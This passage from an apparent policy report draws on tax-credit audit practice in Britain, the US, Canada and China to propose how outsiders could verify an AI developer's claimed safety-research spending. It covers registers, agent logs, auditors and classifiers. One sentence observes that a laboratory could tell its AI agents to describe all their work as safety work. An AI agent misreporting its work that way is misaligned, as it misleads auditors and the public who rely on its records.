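Other judges have been harder to persuade. Tax Notes' *Fifth Circuit Partially Affirms Tax Court Decision in Research Credits Case* reports that, in a case about a company run by Farouk Shami, the Tax Court explicitly disbelieved testimony about how executives spent their time. In Betz v. Commissioner (2023), a designer of air pollution equipment claimed about $500,000 in credits for 19 systems, according to Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court Says Pollution Control Systems Are Not Pilot Models* (2023). The designer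 relied largely on testimony, which the court found vague at times and in conflict with the documents. According to Baker McKenzie's *All Betz are off*, the court cited the shipyard's defeat in Little Sandy Coal and warned that "shortcut estimates" would not suffice.

By these standards, the laboratory could let the manager of project B estimate how the project's engineers divided their time if it also had the experiment plans, training data and test results for the refusal work. She could not use an estimate to divide the $28 million of shared work.

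### Starting from the audited accounts

The IRS lets some companies avoid most of this dispute. In 2017 it issued a directive, named ASC 730 after the American accounting standard for research costs, telling its examiners to accept a figure based on a company's audited accounts. The company starts with the research expense in those accounts, removes costs the credit does not cover, such as research done abroad, and claims the rest. To use the directive, a company needs assets of at least 10 million dollars and audited accounts that follow American standards. The accounts must show research expense on its own line or in a note, and the company must use the same accounts to reconcile its reported profit with its taxable income.

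There are two good reasons to trust a research expense figure taken from a company's financial accounts. An outside auditor has already examined the accounts, and because research expense reduces reported profit, a company that wants to impress investors has a reason not to exaggerate it. The company's tax claim has to start from this figure, even though a higher one would benefit the company there.

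The directive also reduces the information the IRS receives. A company that uses it makes one entry in Section G for the whole amount. If that entry covers at least 80 percent of the company's eligible spending, the company does not have to list any components. A large company can therefore report less about its projects than a medium-sized one.

A safety rule could borrow this method for the denominator. The laboratory could take its 470 million dollars of research from its audited accounts, and a checker would only have to review any adjustments. The numerator is harder. Developers could add a safety line to the notes to their accounts, and auditors could examine it, but investors would have little reason to object if it were inflated. Moving 20 million dollars of instruction training from capability to safety leaves total research expense and profit unchanged.

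### A register entry for the flagship run

The laboratory's safety comparison in project E shows what an advance entry could look like. Suppose the laboratory copies the flagship model partway through training and continues training the copy on data with detailed texts about dangerous pathogens removed, while the main run goes on as planned. The researchers fill in the middle column of the following entry before the copy's training starts, and the last column when they have the results.

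| Item | Written before the comparison starts | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One copy of the model, under its own job code | Unchanged |
| Hypothesis | The copy will correctly answer at least 20 percent fewer questions useful for making biological weapons | 12 percent fewer, so the hypothesis failed |
| Intended harm reduction | Less help for someone trying to make such a weapon | Too small to rely on without other safeguards |
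| Expected capability effect | None on the flagship; the copy loses at most 1 percent on general tests | None on the flagship; the copy lost 0.4 percent |
| Staff | Ten researchers for one quarter, 1 million dollars | As planned |
| Compute | 7 million dollars at the laboratory's standard rate | As planned |
| Outcome | Left blank | Filter not adopted; report and code filed |

The 8 million dollars counts even though the hypothesis failed, just as Estech's abandoned reporting tool counted. A register that rewarded only successes would encourage researchers to predict small, safe results. The separate job code matters because the main run and the copy use the same chips and much of the same code. If the engineers booked the copy's computing under the main run, the laboratory, much like Phoenix, would have a large number of hours and no way to show an outsider what they were for.

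The laboratory should be able to amend an entry, as long as it keeps the old version and dates the new one. A change of aim would need a new entry, as it would in a list of projects fixed before each quarter. Earlier costs would stay under the original aim.

None of the tax forms has an equivalent to the expected capability effect. Researchers would have to predict this effect before they had any results to defend. If the copy had gained 5 percent on general tests and the laboratory had then applied the filter to its next model, a checker could compare the gain with the prediction and ask whether further work on the filter still counted as safety work.

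Even with an honest entry for the shared part of project B, the checker would still need one of the rules for projects with two purposes.

### Cost, secrecy and careful wording

Keeping the register would cost little compared with the research. Suppose the laboratory registered 200 experiments separately in a quarter, and each entry, including the update at the end, took four hours of a researcher's time. If a researcher earns 400,000 dollars for 1,800 hours a year, those 800 hours would cost about 178,000 dollars, or 0.4 percent of the 40 million spent on safety research. The burden would be heavier for exploratory work, where someone may try ten ideas in a day, so the laboratory should be able to cover such work with one entry and a fixed budget. Very small developers could have an exemption like the one in Section G.

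Reconstructing records later costs much more than keeping them at the time. Hehle says the spreadsheets and interviews that most accounting firms use to prepare claims were not designed for Section G. CodeROI (2026) argues that a company has to add up each engineer's time project by project, because it cannot work backwards honestly from a total. CodeROI sells software for this purpose and so has an interest in this claim, but Nevco's experience supports it. The law firm Miller Canfield advises clients in *Tax Court Decides Two Research Credit Cases* to document experimental work when it happens or soon afterwards.

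A more serious objection is that an entry for project E would reveal when the laboratory was training its flagship model, roughly what it paid for the experiment and which data it thought important. Tax authorities keep such details confidential, but readers of a public safety claim would have no comparable body to rely on. The AI Futures Project would count the work only if it were published, which would expose even more. To expose less, the laboratory could show full entries to an outside checker and publish only a digital fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from the text. Outsiders could not work out the entry from the code, but if the laboratory later changed a word, the code would no longer match.

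The fingerprint would not stop a laboratory from registering two opposite predictions and revealing only the one that came true. Numbering the entries in sequence and showing the checker all of them would prevent this.

Companies also learn to write what officials want to read. Canada's three questions closely follow the legal definition of research, so a claimant who knows the definition knows how to answer them well. According to The Tax Adviser, American officials complained years ago that most studies supporting research credit claims were "prepackaged submissions", often based on oral testimony and estimates. The same would happen with a safety register. Companies would add a sentence about reducing harm to every project's entry, and a laboratory with its own language model could produce such sentences with almost no effort.

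The register should give most weight to statements that can turn out wrong, such as "the copy will lose at most 1 percent on general tests", rather than statements too vague to be proved wrong, such as "this work will make the model more trustworthy". One wrong prediction would mean little, since research is uncertain. But if a laboratory predicted no capability gain in 40 entries and found large gains in 15 of them, a checker would have good reason to doubt its next 40.

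### Using agents' logs as records

Much of the work in AI laboratories now leaves a detailed record automatically. When an AI agent runs an experiment, the system can log the instructions it received, the code it ran, the computing it used and the time of each step. CodeROI's product similarly builds evidence for tax claims from human programmers' ordinary work, without timesheets or surveys.

Logs would solve the problem that defeated Nevco, because they show tasks as well as hours. They would also measure computing use more precisely than any manager's estimate. For the copy in project E, the laboratory could add up the chip time of every job under its code to get the 7 million dollars, without relying on anyone's memory.

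AI agents' records would be much weaker evidence of purpose. An agent that trains a small model on filtered data leaves almost the same trace whether the laboratory wants a safer model or a cheaper one. The best clue is the instruction a person gave at the start, and the laboratory can write that instruction with the checker in mind. It could also tell its agents to describe all their work as safety work. Phoenix's timesheets show that having many records doesn't help if nobody explains them, and tens of thousands of agents would produce far more records than any court has had to read.

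Logs and register entries would work best together. Each agent would need a register number before starting a job, just as the names in Section G have to match the company's books. Computation without a number would count as capability research, so the laboratory would lose credit whenever it forgot to label a safety experiment. A checker could then pick jobs at random and compare what the agents did with the work planned in the register. The IRS already lets companies support their claims with statistical samples but still requires them to keep the underlying records. For agents, those records would include the full logs, stored where the laboratory could not edit them.

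## Who checks claims, and how often costs are relabelled

A register entry or an agent's log is useful only if someone outside the laboratory reads it and knows enough to disagree with it. An inspector reading the entry for the safety comparison in project E could confirm from the job records that $7 million of computing went to the copy of the model. But to decide whether anyone could have predicted the result, she would need to know what researchers had already learned about filtering training data. Tax authorities have this problem with every technical claim, and some have also measured how often claims are wrong.

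### Who judges whether work is research

In Britain, the test depends on what a competent professional could readily work out, so a company usually has to put one forward. This is often the project's leader, who knows the work best but also has an interest in the result. Caseworkers at HMRC, the tax authority, assess the claim, sometimes with help from in-house specialists. If the two sides cannot agree, the company can appeal to a tribunal.

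The Canada Revenue Agency employs research and technology advisers, who have scientific or engineering training, to review the technical side of claims while other staff check the costs. The Canada Revenue Agency's *Eligibility of Work for SR&ED Investment Tax Credits Policy* also expects companies to identify research with the help of technical staff who did the work, know it well or were responsible for it. Judges are not bound by an adviser's opinion. They still use five questions from Northwest Hydraulic Consultants v. The Queen (1998):

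1. Was there a technological uncertainty that routine engineering or standard procedures could not remove?
2. Did the claimant form hypotheses aimed specifically at reducing or removing it?
3. Did the claimant follow the scientific method, including testing and revising those hypotheses?
4. Did the work lead to a technological advance?
5. Did the claimant keep a detailed record of the hypotheses, tests and results as the work progressed?

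The Tax Court of Canada has noted that the Federal Court of Appeal endorsed these five questions again in 2022. A claimant has to satisfy the court on the balance of probabilities, and Federal Courts Reports summarises an appeal by a claimant that failed to do so. The agency began using a different "how and why" approach in August 2021. Ryan's *Tax Court Opens Canned SR&ED Tax Credit Claim* reports that the Tax Court still used the five questions in a dispute over a vinegar-based drink whose early cans had exploded.

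In the United States, the IRS can assign its own engineers to help examine a claim, and either side can call expert witnesses at trial. The judge who decides the case often needs little technical knowledge. For example, the flour mill and the plumbing designers lost mainly because they had not shown how they formed and tested hypotheses.

In Australia, the industry department and a board called Industry Innovation and Science Australia decide whether activities are research, while the tax office checks what they cost. Under a similar arrangement for AI, a technical panel would decide whether refusal training is safety research, and accountants would check that it cost 12 million dollars. Neither group would need the other's skills. The arrangement would help less with the 28 million dollars of shared work in project B, because the amount there depends on the technical judgement.

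### Get Onbord and the burden of proof

HMRC, the British tax authority, lost a case about AI software in which it had no expert of its own. According to ICAEW's *Software company wins R&D tax relief case* (2024), Get Onbord set out to develop a new AI process to automate "know your client" checks, which banks and other businesses use to verify customers' identities and assess the risk of dealing with them. HMRC was not convinced that the project was research.

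The First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, ruled for the company and found that the company's witness was a competent professional in the field. The HMRC caseworker at the hearing had no software experience. According to the accounting firm RPG Crouch Chapman, the caseworker had relied on HMRC's digital team but could not state the team's credentials.

The company had the burden of proof throughout, but the tribunal accepted that the burden of producing evidence can shift. Once a company has given credible evidence from a competent professional, HMRC must respond with evidence of its own, and an unnamed specialist's doubts are not enough. Kingsley Napley's *Get Onbord Limited* (2024) describes the decision as helpful guidance on the evidence that both sides need.

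Tax advisers had long complained about this. Greene's *What does it take to prove an R&D tax relief claim* says that HMRC too often said it had consulted "internal specialists" and was not satisfied. ACCA's *A new dawn* argues that HMRC officials read the written descriptions of a project and in effect make themselves the competent professionals. These critics act for companies or train the people who do, but the tribunal's findings support them in this case. The barrister Thomas Chacko's more measured *Get Onbord and Tills Plus* compares the decision with another from the same year and concludes that tribunals will support claims if companies present the right evidence. First-tier decisions do not bind later tribunals.

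A safety regulator could easily end up in the position HMRC was in. Suppose the laboratory's head of alignment testifies that $20 million of the $28 million of shared work in project B served safety. If the regulator had nobody qualified to contradict her, the laboratory's safety total would rise from $40 million to $60 million and its share from 8.5 to 12.8 percent. Many of the people with the expertise to contradict her work for AI developers, often hold shares in them, and have signed agreements not to discuss what they know.

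### How often British claims are wrong

HMRC has better figures on wrong claims than most tax authorities because it checks some at random. It first estimated that error and fraud accounted for 3.6 percent of research relief in 2020-21, or £336 million. After the random checks, it raised the estimate to 16.7 percent, or £1.13 billion, according to ICAEW's *Half of all R&D claims by SMEs at least partly non-compliant*. The estimate for the small and medium-sized company scheme rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent, according to TaxWatch's *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023).

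A tax authority that examines only suspicious claims has to guess how many of the others are wrong, and HMRC's guess was far too low. Around half of all claims contained some error. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than a tenth of the claims it sampled, but many errors were large. It refused the whole amount in almost one in three sampled claims because no qualifying research had taken place, according to Not Ltd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud*. Claims prepared with a specialist research-credit agent were slightly more likely to be wrong.

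HMRC responded by doubling the number of staff who check research claims, setting up an anti-abuse unit in July 2022, and making companies submit the additional information form from August 2023. In April 2023 the government also cut the rates of relief for small companies, which made doubtful claims less profitable.

| Year | Error and fraud as a share of relief | Value | Share in the small-company scheme |
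|---|---|---|---|
| 2020-21 | 16.7% | £1.13 billion | 24.4% |
| 2021-22 | 17.6% | £1.34 billion | More than a quarter |
| 2022-23 | 9.9% | £759 million | 14.7% |
| 2023-24 | 6.4% | £493 million | 11.1% |

The 2021-22 total comes from Kingsley Napley, the 2022-23 figures from ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025*, and the last row from the accounts that HMRC published in 2026. Those accounts also give an illustrative rate of 5.3 percent for both 2024-25 and 2025-26, which HMRC will replace once it has completed enough checks.

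The recent improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. HMRC puts the 2023-24 rate anywhere between 3.8 and 11.1 percent. It also says the small-company rate was not statistically different from the year before, so the fall from 14.7 to 11.1 percent could be chance. HMRC has changed its methods as well. It began estimating on an accruals basis for 2022-23, and for 2023-24 experienced caseworkers reviewed random samples of large companies' claims for the first time. The fall since 2020-21 is probably too big for chance to explain, but HMRC changed the rates, the forms and the staffing at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

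Even with the lower rate, the head of the National Audit Office qualified his opinion on part of HMRC's accounts because of material fraud and error in research reliefs and Child Benefit (*HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*).

If the example laboratory had overstated its 40 million dollars of safety research at the 2020-21 rate for small British companies, the correct figure would be about 30 million, or 6.4 percent of its research. At the 2023-24 rate it would be about 36 million, or 7.6 percent. Measuring an error rate requires a definition. HMRC could conclude that a third of the sampled claims contained no research because the government had defined research. A checker could not reject the laboratory's 22 percent on similar grounds, because the figure is correct by the laboratory's own definition.

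### Did enforcement deter valid claims?

The number of British claims fell by 21 percent in 2022-23, to 65,690, according to HMRC's *Research and Development Tax Credits Statistics* (2024). It fell by another 26 percent the next year, mostly because companies made fewer small claims, according to ICAEW's *New HMRC tool for R&D tax relief claims*. *R&D tax credit claims fall 17 per cent as SME claims drop* (Ingham, 2026) reports the latest count, an estimated 40,325 claims in 2024-25. But companies claimed 5 percent more relief, a total of £8.2 billion, and 6 percent of claims accounted for 69 percent of the money. HMRC believes the additional information form is a main reason for the fall in the number of claims.

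The totals do not show whether the missing claims were bad ones. RCK Partners, a firm that advises on research funding, surveyed more than 250 finance chiefs at small and medium-sized companies that do research. Ingham (2026), in *Six in ten firms cut R&D spending after HMRC fraud crackdown*, reported that nearly a quarter had decided not to claim, rising to nearly half among companies with 250 to 499 staff. A third had hired fewer technical staff than planned, and one in five had cancelled projects. Peter Roscoe, a co-founder of RCK, praised HMRC for reducing fraud but said its inquiries were inconsistent, with some inspectors asking a few targeted questions while other inquiries could last two years.

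The government replied that the survey covered a tiny fraction of small companies. RCK also has a commercial interest in easier claims, and the respondents were explaining their own decisions after a cut in relief that would have led some of them to spend less anyway. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how much research the country lost, but better evidence that some companies with genuine research gave up claiming. Cooper Parry's *HMRC Annual Report 2024-25*, also from an adviser, supports this second point by describing companies that withdrew valid claims during an enquiry. If HMRC counted those withdrawals as errors, its estimates of error would be too high.

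AI developers could afford an inquiry much more easily than a company with 20 staff. But a developer that publishes no safety figure avoids the inquiry, and most developers already publish none. Strict checks on voluntary claims could therefore lead to fewer published figures, unless the law also required developers to publish them.

### Two studies of relabelling

Economists have looked for relabelling in the accounts of many companies at once, whereas random checks find errors one claim at a time. The best evidence comes from China. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a programme that cuts a company's tax rate to 15 percent if its research spending reaches a set share of its sales. Since 2008 the ordinary rate has been 25 percent, and the minimum share has been 6 percent for small companies, 4 percent for medium-sized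 ones and 3 percent for large ones.

A small change in reported research can therefore greatly reduce a company's tax bill. Suppose a company with sales of 100 million yuan and a profit of 10 million spends 3.5 million on research but needs to report 4 million to qualify. If its accountant relabels 500,000 yuan of office costs as research, its tax bill falls from 2.5 million to 1.5 million yuan without any additional research.

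Chen and colleagues used tax records to see whether companies did this:

1. They counted companies at each level of research spending and found many just above the thresholds.
2. They looked at a group of companies that the programme had not affected before 2008, to make sure that the tax cut caused the pattern.
3. They examined administrative expenses, because Chinese accounting rules place research within that category. Administrative expenses other than research dropped sharply at the thresholds.
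4. They built a model in which companies could reach a threshold either by doing more research or by relabelling, and estimated how much of each would best fit the data.

The programme raised reported research by an estimated 25 percent at large companies, 17 percent at medium-sized companies and 10 percent at small companies in 2011. On average, relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of the research that companies reported. The study found no evidence that companies had also moved costs from other categories or delayed sales to improve the ratio.

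The drop in administrative expenses is strong evidence that some companies moved costs, but it doesn't show which ones. A company that had overlooked genuine research costs, and started looking for them once they were worth money, would show the same drop. The 24.2 percent also depends on the model's assumptions about the cost of relabelling. It describes Chinese companies under a programme with an unusually large reward at a single point, so there is no reason to expect the same rate elsewhere.

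The American study *Limits of tax regulation* (Laplante and colleagues, 2019) examined "strategic R&D classification", in which companies use ambiguity in the tax rules to classify indirect costs as research. When the study's measure of this practice rose by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, companies' effective tax rates were 1.7 percent lower in their published accounts and 1.5 percent lower when measured by the cash they paid.

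They also found that companies that did more of this carried larger liabilities for uncertain tax benefits, meaning tax savings the authorities might refuse. This suggests managers knew some of the claims were doubtful. But the finding is a correlation, and some ambiguous costs may well have been research. Unlike the Chinese study, this one does not give the share of reported research that was really something else.

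A minimum safety share for AI developers would work much like the Chinese thresholds. If a regulator required 10 percent, the example laboratory would need 47 million dollars of safety research but have 40 million. It could do another 7 million dollars of safety research or relabel a quarter of the shared work in project B. The Chinese results suggest that a regulator should check developers just above the threshold most closely.

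There are too few large developers to detect relabelling by counting how many fall just above a threshold. A checker could still use the third step inside one laboratory. If spending on safety research rose from 40 to 60 million dollars and spending on instruction training fell from 20 million to nothing, while the same engineers ran the same jobs, the laboratory would only have relabelled its instruction training as safety research.

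Chen and colleagues also found that when relabelling is common, a threshold can stimulate real research more cheaply than an ordinary credit, because officials can concentrate their checks on the companies that apply. A safety regulator could concentrate its checks under any rule, since it would have only a handful of developers to watch.

### Who could check an AI developer

The AI Futures Project suggests several possible auditors for rules on how developers divide their compute: independent organisations, which the government might certify as it does college accreditors; a government agency; staff from other developers; whistleblowers; and AI systems. It says their access could range from published material alone to what an employee can see, and that they could be based permanently inside the company.

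| Checker | What it could see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors with employee-level access | Job records, code and internal plans | Few qualified people, and the developer may choose or pay them |
| A government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Might need an act of Congress to compel audits |
| Staff of rival developers | Anything they are shown, with the skill to understand it | Would learn trade secrets and have a reason to find fault |
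| Whistleblowers | What they happened to work on | Depends on someone being willing to speak |
| AI classifiers | Every job | May make errors that nobody notices |

According to the AI Futures Project, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has had employee-level access at Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei presented this as a first step towards controlling the pace of AI development, so checking a safety percentage would be an extra task for the evaluators. Their terms of access would matter most, because an evaluator who can read job records but has no right to publish a disagreement would add little to the developer's own figure.

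Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its own safety framework would check a spending claim only if the framework included one. An annual audit would also be slow to catch problems with a promise like OpenAI's 2023 pledge, which began to go wrong within months if the team's members were right.

Employees revealed that shortfall. The AI Futures Project thinks that staff interviews and whistleblower protection might even be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. That seems more plausible for a team that never received its chips than for project B. An engineer can testify that the chips did not arrive, but she may not know whether her training examples served safety.

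Auditors could check a sample of claims. Suppose the laboratory registers 200 safety experiments in a quarter, and an auditor draws 30 at random and spends two working days on each, which would take her about the whole quarter. If she found that three were not safety research, the true share of mislabelled experiments could still be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent. It would be better to check all the largest projects and sample only the small ones, because a few projects account for most of the spending.

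Pressure on auditors may be harder to deal with than their workload. The AI Futures Project expects companies to lobby the assessors who judge how risky their systems are, and thinks corruption would be easier to catch in compute rules because they are more black and white. This is true of counting the chips a project used, but much less true of deciding whether the project counts as safety work, which takes judgement unless the rule avoids the question, as the requirement to publish the work does.

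### Using AI to sort the work

AI systems could read far more job records than any team of auditors. The auditor could also wipe an AI system's memory after the check, as the AI Futures Project points out, which would protect the developer's secrets. Anthropic has already used its models in a similar way. It disclosed that they rated the work for its September 2026 estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work.

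Self-rating creates a conflict of interest, and even an unbiased classifier would probably overstate a small category. The example laboratory spends 470 million dollars on research, of which 40 million is safety research. If a classifier correctly labelled 90 percent of the safety research and wrongly labelled 5 percent of everything else as safety, it would count 36 million dollars of real safety research plus 21.5 million of other work, for a total of 57.5 million. The laboratory could then honestly report a safety share of 12.2 percent, when the true share is 8.5 percent.

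An auditor could correct for this by checking a random sample by hand. She would find that more than a third of the money the classifier had labelled as safety spending was mislabelled. She would have to repeat the check whenever the laboratory changed the classifier or its agents learned to describe their jobs differently. An outsider should choose the sample, since the laboratory could otherwise steer her towards jobs with clear descriptions.

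### What a false claim would cost

In Britain, the penalty for overclaiming research relief can reach 30 percent of the unpaid tax if the company was careless and 100 percent if it acted deliberately and hid the error. In the United States, the penalty is usually 20 percent.

California's SB 53 comes closest to directly penalising a false safety figure. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk, and the state's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for each violation. It is an open question whether a safety spending share counts as a statement about managing risk. The law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty for one false statement would be 0.2 percent of the example laboratory's development spending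 in a single quarter.

Companies can lose larger sums under securities law. When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, including blog posts like the one in which Anthropic gave its 6 percent estimate, investors generally have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused their losses.

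Either way, the falsehood must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A developer that relabels its research as safety work still reports the same profit, so a court might well conclude that investors did not care. But if a developer could lose the right to train new models when its safety spending fell below a legal minimum of 10 percent, investors would have good reason to want an accurate figure.

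The vagueness of the word "safety" also protects developers. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of 400,000 dollars for claiming to use AI in ways they did not, but those claims were plainly untrue, whereas the laboratory's 22 percent figure is true under its own definition. The laboratory's legal position would be weaker if it published the figure alone. The Supreme Court held in Omnicare (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Here, that basis included 50 million dollars for running a classifier, repeating routine tests and teaching a model to follow instructions.
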